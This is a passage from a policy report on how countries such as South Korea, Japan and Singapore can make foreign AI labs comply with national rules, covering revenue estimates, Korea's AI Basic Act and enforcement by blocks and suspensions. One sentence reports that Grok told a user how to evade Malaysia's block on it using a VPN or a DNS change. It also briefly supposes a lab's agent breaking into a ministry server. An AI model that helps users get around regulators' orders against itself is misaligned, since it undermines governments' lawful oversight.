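| EU | About 120 million a month for ChatGPT's search feature, in OpenAI's legally required disclosure for the six months to September 2025 | No firm count | No firm total |

For comparison, ChatGPT passed a billion active users worldwide in July 2026, according to *오픈AI '챗GPT' 이용자 10억 명 넘었다* (이, 2026). It passed 100 million paying subscribers later that year, according to *챗GPT 유료 이용자 1억명 돌파…AI 에이전트 ‘닷츠’ 대중화 시동* (Edaily, 2026).

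About one ChatGPT user in ten pays. If that holds for the 18.76 million Koreans on the app, and each subscriber pays $20 a month for the Plus plan, OpenAI earns roughly $450 million a year from them. Accounting for cheaper plans would lower this estimate. Including business sales would raise it, as would accounting for Korea's high rank for subscribers. Finejin's *Koreans spend more time on ChatGPT than on Naver* puts ChatGPT's revenue per download in late 2025 at $8.70 in Korea and $8.80 in the United States, which gives some support for treating Koreans as good customers.

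The stake is much smaller than the revenue, but even if it were only 5% of $450 million, it would be over $22 million. A local representative and a desk that sends incident reports might cost $2 million a year, so OpenAI would accept both unless it feared that many other states would impose expensive versions of the same requirements. An order to retrain a model could by itself cost more than the stake.

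*Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore came second of 121 countries for use of Claude in Anthropic's data, behind Australia. A ranking reported by IANS, an Indian news agency, puts Singapore first in the world for AI adoption, with South Korea fourth and the United States 20th. These rankings measure enthusiasm rather than market size. If half of Singapore's six million people used ChatGPT and a tenth of those paid $20 a month, the revenue would be about $72 million a year. This estimate leaves out Singapore's value to a lab as a regional base.

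A count of users can also overstate how much a lab currently earns in a country, as it may in India. OpenAI launched a plan there in 2025 at 399 rupees a month, less than $5, then gave it away for a year. An Indian user may bring in very little today, though the lab is plainly betting on later sales.

Counting people is an even worse way to estimate a country's value to a lab that sells mainly to businesses. Usage fees brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra calculates that just over 11,900 customers accounted for 74% of revenue in the year to September, and some 40 million smaller customers for the rest. A country's largest few hundred firms may therefore matter more to Anthropic than all of that country's app users together. Leicht argues, in a discussion of bargaining power, that a country without a strong, profitable industry that uses AI may not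 be worth serving once a lab has to pay for compliance and localisation, and that only a very large consumer market could make up for the lack of such an industry.

Korea was weak on this measure until recently. In November 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that the country was outside the top ten for ChatGPT traffic and that no Korean company was among those that had processed a trillion tokens, the units of text by which labs charge. *오픈AI코리아 총괄 "韓 기업용 챗GPT 이용자 1년 새 28배 늘어"* (안, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head in Korea, Kim Kyoung-hoon, said in September 2026 that the number of ChatGPT Enterprise users had grown 28-fold in a year. Kim gave no totals, so the increase may have started from a very low base. He also called Samsung's adoption of ChatGPT for its staff around the world one of the largest anywhere. If OpenAI left Korea, it might also lose Samsung's offices in Texas and Vietnam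 as customers, which Korean sales figures would not show. Samsung and SK are also suppliers. OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025) describes plans for them to raise production of memory chips to 900,000 wafers a month to support its data centres.

The evidence for Japan is only suggestive. OpenAI said in late 2025 that Japan had more corporate API customers than any other country outside the United States. SoftBank's $3 billion a year would be a huge sum for one customer, but SoftBank is also one of OpenAI's largest investors, so its spending doesn't show what other Japanese firms would pay.

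The most useful missing figure is each lab's revenue by country. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) puts Anthropic's foreign revenue in 2025 at $1.5 billion, about a third of its total. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of its revenue that year came from two customers. Any one mid-sized country must have accounted for less than either of them. If the foreign share has held, it was worth about $27 billion a year by October 2026, and a country with 2% of that would bring in $540 million a year.

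Even Anthropic may not know exactly which countries its models are used in, because partners such as Amazon and Google handled 47% of its sales in 2025. A government can require labs and cloud resellers to report their domestic sales, which would give it a better figure than an outside analyst could get. Companies publish counts of their EU users only because the EU's law on online platforms requires it.

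The official should also ask for several years of figures. Claude's monthly app users in Korea rose from about 140,000 to 2.1 million in a year, so an October 2025 estimate of Anthropic's stake there would have been far too low by the following autumn.

### Companies that left, threatened to leave or held products back

No leading lab appears to have permanently left a deployer state over a regulation. The closest evidence comes from other technology companies and from labs that launched products late.

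The best-known test came in 2021, when Australia considered a bill to make Google and Facebook pay news publishers. In January Google told a Senate committee that it would shut its search engine in Australia if the bill passed unchanged. Microsoft then said that Bing, its search engine, would stay and accept the rules. Google stayed too, and signed contracts with large publishers. It had several billion Australian dollars of yearly advertising at stake and a rival ready to take over, so the calculation would have predicted that it would stay. Bing was, however, a much weaker substitute for Google than one leading AI model now is for another.

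Facebook carried out its threat by blocking news in Australia on 18 February 2021. It restored news about a week later, after the government agreed to consider voluntary deals before applying the law to any company. Rod Sims, who then led the competition regulator, put the resulting deals by the two companies at more than A$200 million a year. The government never formally applied the law to either company. They had paid but avoided a legal duty that other parliaments could cite as a precedent, as one would expect if they feared other countries copying the law more than the cost in Australia. A lab may likewise agree voluntarily to terms that it would fight if they were made law. Such commitments are weak because a company can let them lapse. In March 2024, Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would not renew its Australian deals.

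Canada copied the Australian approach in its Online News Act of June 2023. Google settled for C$100 million a year, less than the C$172 million the government had estimated. Meta faced an estimated bill of only C$62 million, but it removed news from Facebook and Instagram in August 2023 and had not restored it two years later.

Meta could do this with little loss because it gave up only news and kept the rest of its Canadian business. By its own account, news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and figures from the web-tracking firm Similarweb showed almost no change in Canadians' use of Facebook in the first weeks. The relevant stake was therefore the value of news links to Meta, which was close to nothing. Fear that other governments would copy Canada's law probably contributed to the decision, since California was considering a similar bill and Meta had made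 the same threat there. But Meta was losing interest in news everywhere, so the Canadian case can't show how much that fear influenced it.

An official dealing with a lab should therefore estimate the stake for the smallest part of its offering that the lab could withdraw to escape the rule. If a rule covers generated images, the lab might switch off its image tool and keep selling everything else. If the rule covers only the newest models, the lab might offer last year's instead. The comparison with Meta does not hold when the lab would have to withdraw its main product. News was marginal to Facebook, but a bank or carmaker that pays for a frontier model would notice at once if the lab replaced it with an older one, and might switch to a competitor.

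Twitch, Amazon's live-video service, left South Korea in February 2024. It said network fees there were ten times those in most other countries and that it was operating at a significant loss. It had already tried reducing video quality. Twitch was losing money in Korea before the government demanded anything, so it had no profit there to protect in a negotiation. Korean viewers could switch to AfreecaTV or a new service from the internet company Naver, which made Twitch's departure easy to bear.

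A lab is unlikely to repeat Twitch's experience exactly. A text conversation uses a tiny fraction of the network capacity of live video, and running Claude for customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion, according to Kahn. But Twitch's costs grew with every hour of viewing, and some AI rules also impose costs that grow with use. A duty to process every request inside the country requires more local machines as use grows, whereas a local representative costs the same for a thousand users or ten million. OpenAI already plans to offer such local processing in Korea, 안 reports, so it evidently expects the cost to be worthwhile for at least some customers.

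The EU's experience is the closest to that of a deployer state, since the delayed products were AI and the companies included frontier labs. Google brought its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, two months later than most of the world, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. OpenAI's video generator Sora arrived in February 2025, nearly three months late. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones for about five months, blaming the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Meta paused the European launch of its assistant in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request and released a reduced, text-only version the following March. Smaller markets have also been left out. OpenAI excluded both Korea and Europe when it gave paying users a memory feature in April 2024.

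Leicht writes that the size of the European economy long compelled technology companies to offer their products there despite the cost of the rules, but that this "has lately started failing". The delays fit that description only partly, because all four products did reach the EU. The clearest refusal was Meta's licence for Llama 4, described above. The delays may also have had causes other than the rules. Sora was so short of capacity at its launch that OpenAI stopped accepting new accounts in the countries where it was available, and opening it to the EU's 450 million people would have added to the demand.

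Open threats to withdraw have been less informative than delays. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would cease operating there if it couldn't. Two days later he said that the company had no plans to leave. He gave up nothing by making the threat, whereas a company that holds back a product gives up sales.

However, delay costs a lab little, especially in a small market. In the worked example, the lab's stake is $30 million a year, so staying away for three months costs it $7.5 million, less than the $10 million cost of complying for a year. A lab that intends to comply eventually may still hold its product back for a few months while it lobbies for a weaker rule.

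## Writing a rule that reaches a company abroad

A parliament may make rules for a company that has no presence in the country, but its officials can't go abroad to enforce them. Lawyers call the power to make such rules "jurisdiction to prescribe" and the power to enforce them "jurisdiction to enforce". In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to legislate about conduct outside their territory, but held that they may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission. Korea can therefore lawfully order a lab in San Francisco to keep records of its safety tests, but Korean inspectors can't enter the lab's offices to read them without permission.

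An American court would be unlikely to help. Courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes, such as those over unpaid invoices, but they traditionally refuse to collect another government's fines. If the company has no office, bank account or other property in the regulator's country, the regulator has nothing to seize.

The standard example is Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition built on photographs from the web. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview had no office in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. By late 2025 there was no public sign that it had paid any of the fines. It also said it had no EU customers, so it had no sales there to protect. AI labs sell to Koreans every day, and a state that can interrupt those sales can put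 pressure on a lab even if the lab has no property there to seize.

### What a domestic representative adds

A domestic representative is a person or firm that a foreign company must appoint inside a country to answer to that country's regulators. The first benefit is that the regulator has a local address, a telephone number and someone who can read its letters. Without a representative, the regulator may have to send a formal notice through diplomatic channels, wait months, and then argue about whether the company received it.

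Korea has used such representatives for years in its telecommunications and privacy laws, and its AI Basic Act now requires large foreign AI companies to appoint them. 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, a column by a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo, lists three tasks for them under the Act. They submit the results of safety work on the largest models, ask the science ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact", and support the company's safety measures for high-impact systems, including by checking that the paperwork is accurate and current. The representative need not be Korean but should be able to deal with officials and users in Korean. The company must publish the representative's contact details online.

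If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the Act treats the company as having done it. This stops a lab from blaming its agent, but it moves liability from the agent in Seoul to the lab in California, where the ministry can't collect. The English High Court considered the opposite question in 2021, when a claimant sued the British representative of an American data company under European-style privacy law. It held that the representative wasn't liable for the company's own breaches. A legislature could make the representative liable by statute, but law firms would then charge far more for the job or refuse it.

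A representative also knows only what the lab passes on. A law firm that receives mail for a lab can't see the lab's training logs and can't tell if the lab has left something out of a report.

### Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 4, it covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. 이 reads this to include a company that offers a Korean-language service or earns money from Korean users, even if it has no server or office in the country. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* suggests the wording may go further than the EU's AI Act, because a system might affect the Korean market indirectly without anyone selling it there.

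Even so, the wording might not cover an incident like the Medicare breach. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act defines users as people who receive AI products or services. If a lab's internal agent broke into a Korean ministry's server, the ministry would be a victim rather than a user, and the break-in might have no effect on any market. The lab's lawyers could at least argue that Article 4 didn't apply.

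A foreign company without an address or place of business in Korea must appoint a representative if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won.
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won.
- It had an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

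A fourth trigger applies to smaller companies, but only after the ministry has fined them for disobeying an order. The ministry therefore has no representative to deal with in the case that led to the fine, when it most needs one.

The revenue tests depend on the exchange rate. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, converts 1 trillion won to $662 million, while Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, puts it at $751 million in November. A company with revenue of $700 million would meet the threshold at the first rate but not at the second. The decree that implements the Act uses the previous year's average rate. The choice of rate does not affect the main labs. OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion was at least 17 times the threshold at either rate.

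ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, objects to the revenue and user-number tests and argues that risk should trigger closer oversight of foreign firms instead. A company's worldwide revenue is a poor guide to what its product does in Korea. But the objection is stronger against burdensome duties than against a requirement to name a contact, because naming one is a small burden and a ministry needs someone to contact before it can find out how risky a product is.

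The word "without" in the condition about a Korean address causes a different problem. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have Korean subsidiaries. 이 (2026), in *[종합] 앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동…"수출통제 곧 해결*, reported that Anthropic promised local teams for sales, technical work, policy and operations when it opened its Seoul office in June. Read literally, the Act might release a lab from appointing a representative once it rents an office in Korea. But a ministry official told ZDNet Korea's 이나연 that the requirement depends on who runs the service, so a lab whose headquarters runs it still needs a representative. The ministry's reading is sensible, but a lab could contest it in court, and better drafting would have avoided the question.

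#### Duties and penalties

| Duty | Who must meet it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a service uses AI | Providers of generative or high-impact AI | A fine of up to 30 million won |
| Label AI-generated output | Providers of generative AI | A corrective order, then a fine if the company ignores it |
| Assess and reduce risks, and report the results | Providers of models above the computing threshold | A corrective order, then a fine if the company ignores it |
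| Plan for risks, explain decisions, keep a human in charge and keep records | Providers of high-impact AI | A corrective order, then a fine if the company ignores it |
| Appoint a representative | Foreign companies that meet one of the size tests | A fine of 20 million won |

South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025, English translation by CSET) defines high-impact AI as systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including drinking water, nuclear facilities, loan decisions and the grading of schoolchildren. A Korean bank that uses a general-purpose model to assess borrowers is working in one of these fields, but the lab that sells the model may not be working in any of them.

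The duty to label is stricter for content that leaves the service. According to the International Trade Administration, a chatbot can disclose its use of AI through a logo or pop-up, but providers should more clearly label images or video that people can download and share. A foreign lab can add these labels without changing its model.

If the ministry suspects a breach of the duties on labels, safety or high-impact systems, Article 40 lets it demand documents and inspect premises. It can then order the company to stop and remedy the breach or, as the law firm Cooley notes, suspend a service that threatens safety. But inspectors at a lab's Seoul office would mostly find contracts and sales records. The evidence about training is in the United States, and the ministry can get it only if the lab hands it over.

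The maximum fine of 30 million won is about $22,500. For the smallest company covered by the test of AI revenue, the share is

*30 million won ÷ 10 billion won = 0.3% of a year's AI revenue.*

The fine is 0.003% of total revenue for a company at the 1 trillion won threshold, and OpenAI earned that much in less than a minute in 2025. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

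The actual fine for failing to appoint a representative is below the maximum, at a flat 20 million won for a first, second or third offence. 이 points out that this rules out a lighter penalty for a first offence. It also rules out a heavier one for a third, which is the greater defect when the offender is a lab. The fine may well be less than a law firm would charge to act as the representative for a year.

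#### The grace period

The ministry has put even these fines on hold, announcing a grace period of at least a year and softening its terms as the start date approached. In September 2025, the ministry planned to defer fines but continue investigations and corrective orders, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. According to Shin & Kim's February 2026 account, the ministry is also suspending investigations and orders, except in exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations.

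The duties have applied since January. A ministry official told Son, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, that the government had deferred only the punishment. The grace period will last until at least 22 January 2027, and the ministry can extend it.

In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026), a law professor at Seoul National University, describes a statute that the ministry modelled on the EU's to get it through parliament quickly and to satisfy activist groups. When opinion turned towards lighter rules, Park writes, the ministry used decrees and guidelines to change how the Act worked instead of asking parliament to amend it. *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is harsher. It notes that the ministry could have added to the list of high-impact uses by decree and deliberately added none.

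Park argues that the ministry's rules make developers protect the businesses that buy their models, although those businesses often control how the models operate. This result, the most awkward one for a foreign lab, shifts some responsibility from a Korean company that Korea can easily reach to a California company that it hardly can.

### Which models meet the computing threshold?

The duty to assess and report risks applies to models trained with a total of at least 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The model must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a broad and significant effect on basic rights. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that fills in the details, including reporting deadlines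 and rules for managing incidents.

In September 2025 the ministry said that no model in Korea or abroad had reached the threshold, though it expected some to do so soon. This was probably wrong, because Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI used four to five times the threshold amount on Grok 3, released in February 2025. The ministry may have counted only totals that developers had confirmed, and xAI had not confirmed one.

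An outsider can estimate the total in two ways. One uses the model's size and the amount of text it learned from:

*operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The model was good enough to alarm American investors, so a computing threshold can miss a strong model from an efficient developer.

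American labs don't publish those numbers for their best models, so an analyst has to estimate from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses around 40% of that capacity. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore does about 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second and reaches 10^26 in 29 days. Labs now have larger clusters and faster chips, so the leading American models of late 2026 almost certainly exceed the threshold. A developer with a thousand H100s would need about eight years, which suggests that the duty falls mostly on foreign labs for now.

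These estimates are good enough for deciding whom to question, but a lab could dispute them. The ministry's simplest source of evidence is California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the same threshold, 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. The law requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A lab that has published such a report can hardly tell the ministry that the model is below the threshold. It could still contest the other two conditions, and "a broad and significant effect on basic rights" leaves much room for dispute.

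### What the companies did

By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the Act took effect, only Anthropic had appointed a representative and reported the appointment to the ministry, according to 이나연. Google had applied and was correcting its application, and OpenAI had not finished the process. Anthropic's representative is its subsidiary, Anthropic Korea, headed for this purpose by a legal executive from the American headquarters.

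Industry sources told 이나연 that the labs were already talking to the ministry about the Act and saw no urgency in filing a form, and that some were waiting to see whether parliament would change the requirements. An official told Son that companies worried less about the fine than about how complying with Korean law would affect their contracts and their position under international law. Presumably they fear that a formal representative would make it easier for others to sue them in Korea. If the official is right, complying involves more than paying one person's salary in Seoul, but it still wouldn't drive a lab out of Korea.

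Korea's privacy law long allowed foreign companies to appoint an unrelated law firm as their privacy representative, which one legislator, quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, called merely "formal" compliance. An amendment that took effect on 2 October 2025 required foreign companies with a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary. Before then, the privacy commission found that AliExpress, Temu and Airbnb already did so, while 16 others, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, used a law firm or another company. The commission told those 16 to switch by 2 April 2026. OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy the day before the deadline.

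The maximum fine for breaking that rule is 20 million won, the same as for failing to appoint a representative under the AI Basic Act, so its size doesn't explain the difference. The privacy rule set a fixed deadline and specified which entity had to serve as representative, and the commission wrote to each company. The commission can also impose much larger fines for misuse of personal data, which gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with it. One company's conduct isn't enough to tell which of these factors mattered most, but an official can copy the first three with little effort.

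Korea's Fair Trade Commission seems to have followed this approach. On 18 November it published guidelines under the e-commerce law that require large foreign platforms to appoint a representative by 21 January 2027, and Lee's report names OpenAI among them. The rule covers platforms with worldwide sales of 1 trillion won or an average of one million Korean users a month. That user threshold is much lower than a million a day, and Claude's 2.1 million monthly app users in October would exceed it if the commission counts app users. The rule can also cover a company that has harmed consumers and been ordered to produce evidence. The commission is giving companies three months to adjust, but it has not moved the deadline, and an official promised to investigate those that miss it immediately.

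The deadline falls one day before the AI Basic Act's grace period could end. By then OpenAI will need a representative under three Korean laws. It could use the same subsidiary for all of them, but each law has its own tests, forms and regulator.

Amendments to the AI Basic Act may bring the rules closer together. A bill from May would make companies with a Korean subsidiary appoint it as their domestic representative, name a responsible person and stay reachable at all times. 이나연 reports that the ministry has had a 50-member group reviewing the Act since March, that a smaller group began drafting clauses in September, and that changes are planned for the last quarter of the year. Larger fines look less likely. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the presidential AI council decided on 6 November that rules for companies should clarify existing standards before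 adding duties. The council had counted 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, so the decision is partly an attempt to limit the number of bills parliament produces. The standards do need clarifying. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) covers a speech given ten days after the decision, in which a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee complained that it was still uncertain who owed which duties under the Act, and that victims had no adequate way to get compensation when an AI agent caused an accident.

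### Japan and Singapore

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires much less of companies. Under Article 7, businesses that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and gives companies guidance and advice. Neither article carries a penalty. The government has said it may publish the names of companies in serious cases. This would hurt a lab that sells to cautious Japanese corporations more than one that sells to teenagers.

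The approach had an early trial in October 2025, when users of OpenAI's Sora 2 were making videos that imitated famous anime characters. The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to prevent infringements, and the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, raised the possibility of using the new Act if the company did nothing. OpenAI had promised copyright holders more control a few days earlier, under pressure from Hollywood as well, so little of that change can be attributed to the Japanese request. Under the Act, Japan can ask a foreign lab for anything, including test results and an explanation of an incident, but the lab may refuse.

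Japan does have a stricter rule about representatives in its company law. A foreign company that does continuing business in Japan must register there and name representatives, at least one of whom must live in the country. Big internet companies ignored this rule for years. In 2022 the justice and communications ministries pressed 48 of them to register, and Google, Meta and Microsoft did so within months. The fine for failing to register is at most a million yen, less than $10,000. As with OpenAI's privacy representative in Korea, officials got a small concession from large companies by asking each for something specific and persisting.

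Singapore has no general AI statute and relies on existing laws and regulators. Park cites its national AI strategy, which calls for rules that vary by risk and sector. Its Personal Data Protection Act applies to organisations even if they have no office in Singapore, and the regulator can fine a large company up to 10% of its Singapore turnover. Under the Online Criminal Harms Act, the government can give orders to foreign online services. In September 2025 the police used it to order Meta to act against scammers impersonating officials on Facebook or face a fine of up to S$1 million.

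Both laws are stricter than anything in Korea's AI Basic Act, but they apply only to particular harms. Singapore can make a lab protect personal data or help stop a fraud. It has no obvious legal basis for demanding a risk assessment of a new model before anything has gone wrong.

Singapore can get some influence over foreign AI labs indirectly, through companies it supervises. In November 2025 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines under which banks would list their uses of AI and manage the risks of each, including those from outside suppliers. A bank that has to explain a model to its supervisor will ask the lab for test results, notice of changes and help after a failure, and write these into the contract. This works well for a country with many large banks. But a contract protects only the bank that signed it, not people who use the same model through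 a consumer app.

### Choices in drafting

Drafters first have to choose whose injury triggers the law. The phrase "users in our country" suits a consumer product, but it leaves out bystanders. If a state wants to be told about break-ins by AI agents that a lab uses internally, the law should cover conduct abroad that harms people, property or computer systems inside the country, whether or not anyone there is a customer.

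The section on representatives should apply to any company whose service is run from abroad, so that opening a local office doesn't cancel the duty. If the company has a local subsidiary, the subsidiary should be the representative. The law should also let the representative accept every kind of notice and order under the Act. Korea's list of three tasks leaves room for dispute about whether a letter on another subject has been legally delivered. The EU's AI Act usefully adds that the representative of a general-purpose AI developer must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, and must tell the AI Office why. The resignation would warn the regulator, though only about things the representative knew.

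Thresholds are often hard to check, so a ministry that has to prove a company exceeds one may never start enforcing the rule. A better rule would require every foreign AI company with paying customers in the country to file a one-page declaration, and would let the ministry presume that a company is covered if it doesn't file one. The law could classify a model as one of the most capable if its developer has reported it as a frontier model in California or the EU. It should also let the ministry designate models by name, because a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will miss efficient models and eventually include ordinary ones.

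Park draws three lessons from Korea for countries that want a lighter version of the EU's law. They should keep the duties of developers legally distinct from those of businesses that use AI, make the rules flexible through international standards instead of vague wording, and separate rules about models from rules about the products built on them. All three would help a state regulate a foreign lab. A lab is more likely to send documents it has already written to meet a recognised standard than to write new ones for a country with 1% of its users. The state can also apply the product rules to local companies that it can inspect.

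Korea originally planned a grace period that deferred fines but kept the ministry's power to investigate. That plan was better than the one it adopted, which suspended investigations as well. Through investigations in the first year, the ministry would have learned which companies are covered, what they can produce and where the wording fails. It gave up most of that information and may have to impose its first fines in 2027 without it.

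## Enforcing the rule with fines, suspensions and blocks

A regulator has five main sanctions against a foreign lab that ignores a rule. It can fine the lab, order it to stop processing residents' data, have its app removed from app stores, have network operators block the service, or forbid domestic organisations to use it. A fine has no financial effect on the lab if nobody can collect it. The other four sanctions can reduce the lab's business as soon as they take effect, but they also take the service away from people who were using it.

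### How each sanction works

Fines take a long time to collect because the regulator has to investigate, hear the company's defence and issue a decision, and the company can then appeal, often without paying in the meantime. If the company loses and still won't pay, the regulator can seize a local subsidiary's bank account or, in many legal systems, money that local customers owe the company. Brazil's Supreme Court went further in September 2024. To cover fines on the social network X, it took 18.35 million reais, about $3.3 million, from the accounts of X and of Starlink, a legally separate satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls. Few AI labs have a sister company with Brazilian customers, so the court could rarely use this method against them.

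An order to stop processing data works faster than a fine. EU data protection law, the GDPR, lets a national authority ban a company from processing people's personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user typed, so a ban amounts to an order to close. But the authority relies on the company to carry out the order. OpenAI did so in Italy in 2023 by refusing connections from Italian addresses. The Chinese lab DeepSeek removed its app from the Italian app stores in January 2025, but *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the Italian authority found that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. DeepSeek argued that EU law didn't apply to it.

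If the company won't act, the regulator can turn to Apple and Google, which have local subsidiaries and much more to lose. Removing an app from a country's store stops new downloads, but the app stays on phones that already have it, the website still works, and a determined user can register with another country's store. The regulator also needs the power to order the stores to remove an app. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's law on online platforms. The reports weren't binding, neither company removed the app, and Christakis and Raj found it still available in Germany seven months later.

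Network operators usually block a service through the domain name system, or DNS, the directory that turns a name such as grok.com into the numerical address of a server. Most phones and computers use a directory run by their internet provider. The government tells providers to return no address for the blocked name, which takes hours to arrange and costs very little. A user can get around the block by switching to a free directory run by Google or Cloudflare. Providers can instead refuse traffic to the numerical address, but a large service can change its address or share one with thousands of unrelated websites. During its 2024 suspension, X became available again to many Brazilians when it began sending its traffic through Cloudflare. X said this was inadvertent. Providers can also inspect every connection for the site's name, which is more thorough but requires expensive equipment.

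A virtual private network (VPN) gets around all three methods, unless the state blocks VPNs too, by sending the user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server in another country. Brazil's court threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (around $9,000) a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. Malaysia and Indonesia relied on light blocks when they suspended xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reports that Grok's own account on X told a user that a VPN or a change of DNS settings would get around Malaysia's block.

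Professionals quickly find ways around a block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after Italy's suspension of ChatGPT. Output in Italy fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while searches for tools that evade blocks rose. A block that can be evaded this easily won't keep a dangerous capability from anyone who wants it, but it can still hurt a company, because casual users give up and few firms will build a product on a service that they need a VPN to reach.

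Limits on business use are harder to evade because they apply to organisations that the state already supervises. Belgium ordered federal staff to uninstall DeepSeek in 2025. In the Czech Republic, a formal warning from the cybersecurity agency legally obliges operators of critical infrastructure to assess the risk and take countermeasures. An employee can still use a chatbot on a private phone, but a bank can't easily hide a contract with a lab from its auditors. Such a limit could cost a company like Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses, more than losing every consumer in the country. The banks and manufacturers that had to replace the model would also bear a large share of the cost.

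### Why interfaces and downloaded weights are harder to block

An app has a name, a store listing and an address that a network operator can block, but users of a model offered through an API may see none of these. The user's phone connects to, say, a travel website, whose server forwards the question to the lab, perhaps from a data centre in another country. The user's internet provider sees only a visit to the travel website. During Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, an Italian developer put up a site called PizzaGPT that passed visitors' questions to OpenAI's model in this way.

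The government can block the API's address, but this stops only requests sent from inside the country. If the lab sells through Microsoft or Amazon, its traffic is also mixed with that of hospitals, shops and ministries that rent ordinary computing from the same company. It makes more sense to order domestic businesses to stop using the API and cloud resellers to stop selling it to local customers. Both have to obey and can tell the regulator who is using the model.

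Regulators have even less to block once a model's weights have been downloaded, because the copies run without the developer. Christakis and Raj cite an American government evaluation that found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose 960% in the nine months after the company released its R1 model, while regulators on several continents were acting against its app. They conclude that the regulators had no discernible effect on the company's growth worldwide. The figure isn't enough to establish that, because downloads started from a low base and nobody knows how fast they would have grown otherwise. It does show that acting against an app doesn't stop the weights from circulating.

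Whether this matters depends on the reason for the block. South Korea suspended DeepSeek's app because it was sending Koreans' data abroad, and a Korean firm that runs the model on its own machines sends nothing to DeepSeek. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws... Resumption timing is undecided* reports that during the suspension Ko Hak-soo, the head of Korea's privacy regulator, said companies' use of open-source models should be encouraged as long as the authorities watched for security problems. If the concern is what the model can do, such as making sexual images of real people, a private copy is worse than the app because the developer can no longer add a filter.

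### Seven suspensions

The table shows the length of each suspension in days. Italy's order against DeepSeek did not lead to a settlement, but the company cooperated with Korea.

| Case | Legal basis | Main demand | Days suspended | What the company changed | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | GDPR | Explain the use of personal data, let people object, check ages | 28 | Privacy notice, objection form, age question at sign-up | Largely, though the regulator later alleged that OpenAI had not run a publicity campaign it ordered |
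| Italy and DeepSeek, 2025 | GDPR | Stop processing Italians' data | More than 360, and still in force in January 2026 | Left the Italian app stores; later added European privacy terms and a representative | No settlement |
| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Personal Information Protection Act | Disclose and justify transfers abroad, delete data already sent, publish a policy in Korean | 72, for new downloads only | Korean policy, opt-out from training, age checks, representative, end to some transfers | Apparently; the regulator planned inspections twice a year |
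| Indonesia and Grok, 2026 | Rules on prohibited content for registered online services | Prevent sexualised images of real people | 22 | Written promise of new safeguards | Not known |
| Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | Communications law | The same | 12 | X said it had added safeguards | Not known |
| Philippines and Grok, 2026 | Laws on cybercrime and child abuse | The same | 5 | Promise to remove image manipulation | Not known |
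| Brazil and X, 2024 | Internet and company law, through court orders | Block certain accounts, pay fines, appoint a representative | 39 | Did all three | The representative remained, but disputes over court orders continued |

#### Italy and ChatGPT

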